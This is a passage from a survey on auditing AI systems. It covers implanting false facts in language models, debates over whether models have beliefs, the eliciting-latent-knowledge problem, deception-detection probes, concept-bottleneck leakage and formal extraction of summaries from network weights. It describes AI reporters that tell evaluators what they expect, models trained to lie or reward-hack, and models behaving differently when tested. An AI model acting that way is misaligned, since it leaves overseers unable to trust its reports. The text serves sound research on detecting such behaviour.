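A model can also affirm a statement without using it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts in language models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, and measuring how deeply the models believed them. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

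They compared three ways of implanting a fact. One was a persuasive instruction in the prompt. Another was a direct edit to the weights. The third was further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They measured belief depth in three ways:

- Generality: does the model apply the fact when nobody mentions it? After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for smart-oven software and for an estimate of bakeries' maintenance budgets.
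- Robustness: does the fact survive a warning that the model's recent training was false, a request to find errors in a text that repeats the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model?
- Internal representation: does a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false statements by the model's activations, class the implanted claim as true?

Facts implanted by a prompt affected related tasks, but models often abandoned them under pressure. Weight edits did badly on most tests. Training on documents often succeeded on all three measures, and usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a fact. Extra reasoning rarely made models abandon the fact, since they changed position partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

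Training instilled the absurd facts less robustly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would get a clear but misleading answer.

In a harder test of internal representation, Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to pick out the false ones. The probes caught most of them, but missed every false fact about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents differ from ordinary text in other ways, such as how often they express surprise.

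The most important result for an auditor may come from a side experiment, in which more varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly increased its use of the fact in related tasks. Two models can therefore give the same direct answers but differ in how far they act on them. One weakness is that another language model graded the responses and the researchers left out ambiguous ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model had no clear position.

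Later work has found further limits. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to absorb whatever facts its prompt supplied. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when repeatedly challenged. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used similar tests on an implanted belief about reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing it). Training on reward hacking still caused broader misbehaviour despite the implanted belief.

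### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers would object to calling any of this belief. Shanahan thinks that belief is tied to behaviour, and a function from tokens to probabilities doesn't behave in any ordinary sense. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the larger systems that people build around such functions. He insists that his point is about how to use words, not a metaphysical claim about what these systems are.

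*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model's internal states may represent the world without being beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false and other representations need not be. It therefore finds too simple the argument that models know Paris is the capital of France, knowledge is a kind of belief, and so models have beliefs. The distinction raises a difficulty for a network trained to predict text, because predicting a falsehood is a success wherever people usually write that falsehood. Later training for accurate answers reduces the difficulty, but it rewards answers that graders accept, which aren't always true.

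It is also unclear whose beliefs they would be. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may be playing a role or may hold a view only in certain contexts, and that implanted beliefs are open to the same doubts. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained to pretend a fact was true didn't believe the fact once they removed the instruction to pretend.

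In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein suggest four conditions that would justify the word: an internal representation should be mostly accurate, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and influence what the model does. The experiments above suggest that present models satisfy these conditions to different degrees on different subjects, so it is probably a mistake to give a single verdict for all of a model's answers.

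A model may know the rules for asserting beliefs without following them. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly recognised that something was wrong, but the situations in which they expected another speaker to say such a sentence differed from those in which they would say it themselves. In their reasoning, they often named G. E. Moore, the philosopher who described the paradox, which suggests that they were recalling a fact about these sentences.

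For many audits, auditors do not have to settle whether a model believes anything, because its decision to turn down an applicant has the same effect either way. They need to know only what the model is disposed to do under stated conditions, and can use "belief" as shorthand for a pattern that predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such patterns exist. They took cases from three areas, including whether to screen patients for kidney disease, and asked for 16 outputs on each case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest.

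This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that the most capable models respond to one question in a stable way however an auditor asks it. It doesn't show that their answers to different questions are logically consistent, because each result covers only a single unknown. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief could change as a model reasoned, so an auditor has to say whether a finding concerns the model in general or one conversation with it.

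The appeal to dispositions doesn't cover every audit. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, so an auditor who accuses a model of lying needs some account of what it believes. And a model that can detect testing may have different dispositions with auditors than with other users.

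## Matching the auditor's words to the network's concepts

Interpolation takes the meaning of the symbols for granted. The strongest summary of the lending rules in G and A is G → ¬A whatever the letters stand for. An auditor who is unsure what a written policy means by G can ask the lender. A network's concepts come out of training, and their names come from whoever labelled the data. (The same gap opens when a template turns a Boolean variable into an English sentence for a language model.)

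Suppose a network monitors a storeroom through a camera. It has an output labelled "safe" and rings an alarm exactly when that output is off. The camera always worked during training, so the label fitted "looks safe on camera" just as well as "is safe", and the network learned to compute whether the room looks safe on camera.

| Room | Camera | "Safe" output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | working | on | silent |
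| intruder | working | off | rings |
| intruder | replaying an old recording | on | silent |

The strongest summary using only "safe" and "alarm" is that the alarm rings exactly when "safe" is off. This is true in every row, but an auditor who reads "safe" as an ordinary English word will wrongly conclude that the alarm rings whenever there is an intruder. The calculation is correct, but her conclusion also requires that whatever looks safe on this camera is safe, which no amount of work on the network can establish. Padoa's method shows that the picture doesn't determine whether the room is safe, because an empty room and a replayed recording of one give the network the same picture.

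Formal guarantees have the same limit. According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), a guarantee covers what the user wants only if the specification captures the requirement and the network's calculations are consistent with the intended meaning of the symbols.

### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

Some systems use a network to pick out concepts in an image and then apply fixed rules to them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and training rewards only correct decisions. A network that classes pedestrians as red lights still makes every decision correctly, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

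More training data sometimes rules out a shortcut. If a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 to the training data leaves only one reading of 4. But no amount of driving data helps, even if it covers every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that, in logical terms, the network has found an interpretation that satisfies all the rules but isn't the one their author intended.

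The mistake becomes apparent when the rules change. An ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency, so an ambulance using this network would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would not have prevented this, because the proof would have been about whatever the network classes as a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues note that direct labels for the concepts would help but are usually unavailable.

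### The vault and the two reporters

A more capable network may have a concept for exactly what the auditor wants to know and still give her the wrong answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, but some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

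The obvious remedy is to add a second part, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these training questions correctly. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations corresponds to the diamond and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and reports that.

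The argument that this is a serious problem has five premises:

1. The predictor's calculations register events that the camera doesn't show. It could not reliably predict the video after someone tampers with the camera if nothing in it reflected the tampering.
2. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand.
3. In those situations, what a person would believe is also true, so the two reporters give identical answers and training scores them equally.
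4. In situations that would fool a person, their answers differ.
5. Nothing guarantees that training will produce the translator and not the simulator.

So the reporter may call the diamond safe even when the predictor's calculations show that it is gone. The problem is worse if the people who label the data make mistakes, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores higher than the translator.

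One objection to the first premise is that a predictor doesn't "know" anything. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they consider only clear cases. The question must be about something concrete, such as whether a diamond is missing, and some feature of the calculation must reliably track it and be the reason the predictions are good. The last premise is easier to dispute, since it is only that training could go wrong. In practice, honest answers to easy questions may generalise to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, because they fear that methods suited to present systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find others.

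### Proposals and counterexamples

They therefore reject a proposal once they can describe one plausible case where it fails. In their first group of proposals, they try to collect training data on which the two reporters disagree.

A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that other people would miss, and record what really happened. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts and checks for every trick a human operator might think of. Such a reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training a network on data may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling human science, so the predictor could still use knowledge that people lack. Finally, people could adopt whatever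 world-model, or internal account of how the world works, gives the best predictions. But the best one might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case nobody could use it to label the data.

The second group accepts that the reporters agree on the training data and tries to make training prefer the translator by adding a penalty:

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
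|---|---|---|
| complexity | the simulator has to contain a whole human world-model | translating from a huge predictor may be more complex still |
| computing time | the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | human-style reasoning may be quick enough on the training cases |
| using late steps of the predictor's calculation | the simulator needs the finished video | what a person will believe may be settled before the truth is |
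| working with many different predictors | a translator suits one predictor, as a dictionary suits one language | a simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| inconsistent answers across cases | a simulator may report tampering in only one of two almost identical cases | a reporter can learn to produce answers that pass the checks |

The failure in the third row is the least obvious. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it's certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet that the robber will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by saying "safe" at that point.

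None of these counterexamples is an experiment, and some are stronger than others. Christiano and colleagues say their own case against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and they leave open whether a clever dataset could make a limit on computing time work. At the time, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returns to the two reporters and proposes varying the evaluator's quality during training, telling the model which quality applies, and then asking for the answers of an ideal evaluator. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so this method also depends on how the model generalises.

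### From a richer world-model to a human one

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano has written that map out. Let s′ be a state of the world as the AI represents it, s a state as a person represents it, and c the map that takes each s′ to the right s. There are then two ways to get from observations to an answer:

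translator: observations → s′ → c(s′) → answer

simulator: observations → s → answer

The upper route uses the AI's understanding of what produced the observations, while the lower one uses only the person's. If a hacked camera shows a diamond, the translator outputs "hacked camera" and the simulator outputs "diamond present". Christiano worries that c may be very complicated, in which case a training process that favours simple functions would produce the simulator.

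Even a perfect c discards information. In his example, the AI represents bacteria, but the person has only the idea of being sick, so c translates many different arrangements of bacteria into the same statement, "Alice is sick". The course of her illness therefore looks partly random to the person, although the AI could predict it. If the person had no concept of sickness either, Alice's cough would also look like unexplained noise.

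This resembles projection, which also merges cases that differ only in hidden details. But projection removes columns from a table that the auditor already has. If an AI's concepts are about bacteria, its table may have no column for "sick", in which case c has to construct one.

The loss could matter. Suppose the AI's plan involves machines too small for people to have a concept of them. A translation of the plan into human terms might show people in full control even though the machines could overpower them. Christiano tentatively thinks the loss is tolerable, because events people can't understand harm them only through consequences they can understand, and an honest AI could report those. This offers an auditor some comfort if she asks about consequences, but if she asks only whether everything is normal now, an honest answer could leave out the machines.

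### What a formal treatment proves

Would the problem disappear if the AI and the auditor used the same concepts? Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that it would not. They describe the world as a causal diagram, a set of variables with arrows showing what influences what, in which the AI's answer and its reward are also variables. Their main definitions are:

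- A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it. The reward therefore can't depend on it directly.
- An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the AI's own world-model and observations.
- An AI is robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every distribution of situations in question.
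- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator will consider true.

Honest and truthful answers can differ. A football referee who trusts a 99% accurate linesman will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong.

The theorems assume that the AI's world-model has the same variables as the real world, that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes, and that every question clearly refers to one variable. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions set aside the problem of mismatched concepts. They also ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that has no counterpart in the AI's world-model.

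Their first result is that if the observations determine the answer and the AI is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding true answers rewards honesty. This holds for almost all environments with a single decision that affects only the reward, provided the best decision depends on the state of the world.

The second result, proved under similar restrictions, is that every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. The third result concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between all AIs that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

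The third result follows because, in training, the goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will say" call for exactly the same behaviour. An AI that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent method may select it. Outside training, that AI gives the wrong answer wherever the evaluator would be wrong.

The title overstates the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods favour some functions over others, for reasons that researchers only partly understand, and the penalties in the 2021 report are attempts to exploit this. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network. Still, it shows that a shared vocabulary isn't enough, and that even perfect labels aren't enough if the evaluator could be wrong on cases outside the training data.

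### Probes, and how much freedom to give them

In practice, looking inside a network means finding a function from its activations to a human concept. If the auditor allows any function, she can find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher re-encodes the network's hidden state so that one part stands for a variable of the algorithm, replaces that part with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network ran the algorithm.

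Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted re-encodings, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. In their experiments, language models had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". With flexible re-encodings, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched even models that still had random weights and could not do the task.

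Researchers therefore usually use only linear functions. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it by choosing weights that separate labelled examples of a concept from the rest. Using linear functions avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that the network encodes the concept linearly, which isn't always true.

Probes often do well on data like their training data and much worse on anything else. Studies usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes to detect deception. Three scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar data, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. Almost all of the drop came from the harder of the two. In the training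 data and the easier new dataset, honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in their instructions, whereas in the harder dataset the deception was in the answer itself. The probes may therefore have learned to detect instructions to deceive. Another group's probe reached 0.964 on the harder dataset with a much larger model, so probes may work better on larger models.

A probe can score low even when the activations contain the information it was trained to find. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did separate honest from deceptive answers, but the original probe had picked up features specific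 to role-play. When Yoo and Skapars restricted it to between 8 and 15 well-chosen directions in the activations, it scored close to the probes trained on the new data. Choosing those directions required labelled examples from the new datasets, which an auditor may not have. When a language model chose directions from descriptions alone, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on another.

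*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces the ambiguity between the two reporters on a small scale. A language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to detect the true bit on ally conversations could instead be detecting the answer the task prescribes, because the two are the same there. They are opposites on rival conversations. When the model had been trained to lie to every rival, the probe scored 0.006 on those conversations, meaning it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. That score could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

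Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many training examples, so part of the improvement could come from the extra data, but the activations clearly still contained the true bit. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probes may have read a stored copy of it, and Jayabahu does not claim that the model used it. The practical lesson, which also applies to audits of models trained to keep secrets, is to include cases in which the concept and its most likely substitute differ, though an auditor can do this only for substitutes she has thought of. In the storeroom example, that means staging a break-in hidden by a replayed recording.

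Retraining a probe for each new condition can also make it perform worse. For one version of the prompt, a retrained probe scored 0.080 on rival conversations, while a probe trained on another version and reused unchanged scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on ally conversations.

### Networks with named concepts

Developers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them afterwards. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then compute their output from those predictions alone. A lender's model might predict "high risk" and "lives in a listed area" from an application, then use only those two predictions to make its decision. This looks ideal for an auditor because the concepts in the hidden layer are already named.

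But each prediction is a number, and its exact value can encode information beyond the concept, which is called leakage. Suppose the network gives high-risk members of G a value of 0.91 for "high risk" and other high-risk applicants 0.93. Both predictions are correct, yet the final stage could refuse the first group and approve the second. An auditor who rounds both numbers to "yes" would see no difference between the groups. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to the design, since training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that checking the accuracy of the concepts won't reveal the problem.

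*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether a network decides from its concepts by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a network that relies on them should do no better than chance. One design, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate. A "hard" design, which passes on only yes or no for each concept, stayed at or near chance. Using a hard design is therefore a sensible precaution, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* finds that some leakage can remain.

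Developers have a reason to tolerate leakage, because a short list of concepts may not contain all the information needed for the task. Some designs deliberately let other information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this bypass can greatly reduce accuracy.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four designs as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the output than the true concepts do. ECBM had the lowest score, 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.1084 for the highest-scoring design. But ECBM predicts its output from the image, not from its concepts, so an auditor could find its predicted concepts free of leakage and still learn nothing from them about how it reached a decision.

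## Deriving summaries from a network's weights

An auditor who has a network's weights can write the network as a formula and then forget the symbols she doesn't want, as she did with the lending rules. This method is exact, but it soon takes too much computation, so most researchers in this area give up either completeness or certainty to handle larger networks.

### Turning a network into a formula

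Suppose a lender scores each applicant's income, x₁, and savings, x₂, from 0 to 1, and passes both scores to a network with a single hidden neuron:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The result is positive, meaning that the lender approves the loan, if h is greater than 0.5.

Everything here is linear except the max. A neuron of this kind, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), has two phases: it is active if its weighted sum is above zero and inactive otherwise. A single "or" describes both phases:

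(x₁ + x₂ > 1 ∧ h = x₁ + x₂ − 1) ∨ (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ h = 0)

The rest of the theory consists of the ranges 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the rule that the result is positive exactly when h > 0.5. The theory of a larger network needs one such "or" for every ReLU, with the weights as coefficients.

To forget h, take the two phases in turn. If the neuron is inactive, h is 0 and the result is never positive. If it is active, the result is positive exactly when x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0.5. So

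positive ↔ x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

If the auditor's vocabulary contains only x₁ and the result, she has to eliminate x₂ as well. A positive result requires x₂ > 1.5 − x₁, and x₂ can't exceed 1. Fourier–Motzkin elimination compares the two bounds and finds that a suitable x₂ exists exactly when 1.5 − x₁ < 1. This leaves

positive → x₁ > 0.5

Apart from the range of x₁, that is the strongest summary. If x₂ = 0, then h = max(0, x₁ − 1) = 0, so an applicant with no savings gets a negative result whatever their income. A negative result therefore doesn't restrict x₁ any further, and no condition on x₁ alone guarantees a positive result. The auditor can report that the lender never approves anyone with an income score of 0.5 or less, but she can't name an income that guarantees approval.

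A ReLU network always has a finite strongest summary in terms of its inputs, neurons and outputs, unlike the theory about elephants and their mothers. *Towards Quantifier-Free Interpolation in Array Languages with Unbounded Data Specifications* (2026) proves that a theory has uniform interpolants if every statement of the form "for some value of h, …" has an equivalent without the "for some". Linear arithmetic over the real numbers meets this condition. *On Symbol Elimination and Uniform Interpolation in Theory Extensions* (2025) eliminates "for some" in the same way when the formula also contains functions with no fixed definition. Such a function could stand for a component whose weights the auditor hasn't seen.

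### Why exact analysis is hard

Each neuron can be in one of two phases, so three hundred neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of those combinations may be impossible.

The neuron in the example shows why a clever algorithm probably can't avoid this problem altogether. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron computes "and". The expression 1 − x computes "not", and these two operations together can express any propositional formula. A network can therefore encode any such formula, and its output can be 1 exactly when some interpretation satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an interpretation exists is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

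The difficulty also arises in practice. Programs called verifiers check whether a network has a stated property, for instance that no small change to a certain image alters its classification. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports that verifiers often run into their exponential worst case, so users routinely set time limits and accept that some questions will go unanswered. Finding a strongest summary is in general at least as hard as a single check, because even a summary whose only vocabulary word is "positive" would show whether a positive result is possible.

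### Exact summaries of a small region

In *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) came close to computing a strongest summary for a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

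Ren and colleagues kept one output and eliminated everything else, including the inputs. This leaves the exact range of values that the output can take while the inputs stay within a chosen region. They call this the strongest property of the output. It is the strongest summary of the network and the region together in a vocabulary containing only that output.

Their elimination program, Redlog, could not process the formula for the full network. They therefore chose regions so small that most neurons stayed in one phase throughout, which removes the "or" for those neurons. Redlog could usually process a region in at most a few tens of seconds when six to eight neurons could still switch. One more such neuron could push the time past 1,000 seconds.

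They obtained exact ranges around four of five test points, in 21 to 112 seconds each, when all five inputs could vary by 0.005 on a normalised scale. At 0.01, the computation finished within the two-hour limit for only one point, around which the score for "clear of conflict" lay between −0.02158274 and −0.02157095. At 0.025, it finished for none.

They also kept a different symbol, the size of the region, and calculated how small it must be for that score to move by at most 0.000003. Each input could vary by at most about 0.0046. This calculation took 4.5 seconds because the first one had already identified the neurons that stay in one phase.

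For larger regions, Ren and colleagues had to replace some neurons' formulas with the ranges of values those neurons could take, which ignores how neurons vary together. After splitting a much larger region into 32 parts, they found that the "clear of conflict" score stays between about −522 and 1,453. This proves the property they wanted to check, that the score never exceeds 1,500. The summary is sound but probably not the strongest possible, since the true range may be narrower.

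### Decision diagrams for networks of zeros and ones

Exact analysis of the whole input space is possible for some small networks whose inputs and neurons take only the values 0 and 1. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, start by turning each neuron into a propositional formula. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

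If C is 0, either A or B is enough. If C is 1, it takes both. The neuron is therefore equivalent to

(¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B)

An auditor can use Boole's method to forget C. Setting C to true leaves A ∧ B, and setting it to false leaves A ∨ B. Joining these with "or" gives A ∨ B, so the neuron outputs 1 only if at least one of A and B is 1. Joining them with "and" gives A ∧ B, so the neuron outputs 1 whenever both A and B are 1, whatever C is.

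The formula for a whole network is too complicated to handle this way by hand, so Shi and colleagues convert it into a decision diagram. The simplest type is a flow chart that tests one input at a time, always in the same order, and ends in 0 or 1. They use a more compact type called a sentential decision diagram. Setting an input to 0 or 1 is easy in either type, and joining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t. A program can therefore forget one input exactly with moderate computation. Long sequences of joins can still take exponential time, so forgetting 250 of 256 inputs may be impractical.

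Flow charts of the simple type have another advantage for audits. *BDD4BNN* (2021), which describes a tool for analysing binarised networks, cites Randal Bryant's result that these charts can serve as a canonical form. This means that two equivalent formulas give the same chart if the questions come in the same order and a program has removed all redundancy. A lender and an auditor who each derive a summary could therefore check that they agree by comparing charts.

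Shi and colleagues compiled a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16 black-and-white images, with 98.74% accuracy, into a diagram. The diagram had 5,900 nodes and described the network's answer on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. For one image of a zero, it showed that the network would classify any image with the same three white pixels as a zero. The researchers then filled in the other pixels to draw a one, and the network classified the drawing as a zero. A test on ordinary handwriting would be unlikely to reveal this error.

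They also compared two networks that distinguish ones from twos. The networks had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but flipping the first network's answer took 11.77 pixel changes on average, while flipping the second's took only 3.62. Those averages cover every possible image, and nearly all possible images look like noise. On the test images the gap was smaller, with averages of 4.47 and 2.61.

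Compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard. Rounding its weights makes the task manageable. In tests on neurons with 256 inputs, two digits of precision were enough for 98.6% accuracy at telling zeros from ones, but with five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. A summary of a rounded neuron is exact only for the rounded version, so an auditor who relies on the summary must make sure that version is the one in use.

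### Sufficient conditions from a proof

Many audits would need to explain only one decision, which calls for a Craig interpolant rather than a strongest summary. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues extract such interpolants from proofs about a network in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025).

For example, an applicant to the first lender might have x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8. The network computes h = 0.7, so the result is positive. The applicant's scores, the formula for the network, and the false claim that the result is negative are jointly unsatisfiable. A program can prove this by adding up inequalities. The scores give x₁ + x₂ = 1.7, whereas a negative result requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5.

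An interpolant has to follow from the applicant's scores, contradict the rest, and use only the symbols both sides share, which are the input features. The proof yields several. One takes the threshold from the applicant's side, giving x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.7, and another takes it from the network's side, giving x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. Either condition guarantees a positive result for every applicant who meets it. Labbaf and colleagues call such a condition a space explanation because it covers a region of the input space.

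An applicant who meets the condition is guaranteed a positive result, but one who fails it may get a positive result too. For instance, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.7 omits everyone whose scores add up to 1.6. In this small network, the weaker interpolant happens to cover every positive case. In a larger one, an interpolant from a single input's proof usually covers only part of the class, and an auditor who treated it as the strongest summary would wrongly conclude that everyone outside it gets a negative result.

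Earlier methods produced simpler conditions. An abductive explanation keeps some of the input's exact values and guarantees the class whatever the other features are. Labbaf and colleagues object to the name, because abduction in logic is not restricted to the values of one example. For the applicant above, the explanation has to keep both scores, since neither is enough alone, so it covers nobody with different scores. An interval explanation loosens the values into ranges. Loosening income first gives x₁ > 0.7 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, while loosening savings first gives x₁ ≥ 0.9 and x₂ > 0.6. Either way the region is a rectangle, which can't express that more savings make up for less income. The positive cases form a triangle, and no rectangle inside it covers more than half of its area.

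Labbaf and colleagues compared the three on a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features, with 50 hidden neurons. The figures are averages for one explanation:

| Explanation | Features no longer tied to an exact value | Equations and inequalities | Calls to the solver | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
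| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The interpolants were the fastest to compute and let every feature vary, but they were more than five times as long as the others. In direct comparisons, the interpolants and the interval explanations each covered inputs that the other left out, so the interpolants didn't simply replace the interval explanations. The interval method may have been at a disadvantage because existing software for it handled decision trees. Labbaf and colleagues had to write their own version for networks, and it strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each range.

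The other two networks were an obesity classifier with 15 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, and a digit recogniser with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An interpolant took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to compute for the obesity classifier and 9 to 11 seconds for the digit recogniser. Its length depended heavily on which of five interpolation algorithms produced it. On MNIST, three of them produced 209 equations and inequalities on average. The algorithm that gives the weakest conditions, and so covers the most inputs, produced 67,330.6. The one that gives the strongest conditions kept every feature at its original value, so its explanation only restated the input.

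Simplification had limited success. An exhaustive search for redundant parts cut one set of heart-attack explanations from 51 terms to 3.8, but increased the time for each from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. The same search exceeded the two-hour limit per dataset on the other two networks. A quicker method shortened the obesity explanations slightly for four of the five algorithms, in one case from 45.8 terms to 41.7 on average. On MNIST it timed out for every algorithm except the one that restates the input, where it found nothing to remove. The explanations with some 67,000 terms therefore remained too long to be read in practice, though they are provably correct.

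Projecting a long explanation onto the few features an auditor cares about would destroy its guarantee. For example, the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 projects to x₁ > 0.5, but an income score x₁ above 0.5 doesn't guarantee approval. The projection isn't a necessary condition either, because the explanation may omit part of the class. It shows only where a positive result is possible. Labbaf and colleagues use projections to illustrate their explanations and warn that the projections make the regions look larger than they are.

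They can also let two chosen features vary and hold the others at their original values, which gives a slice through the region. A slice does carry a guarantee, but only for inputs that share the fixed values. For example, an income score above 0.7 guarantees approval for applicants with a savings score of 0.8, but no income score guarantees it for applicants with a savings score of 0.5.

### Fixing and guiding neurons

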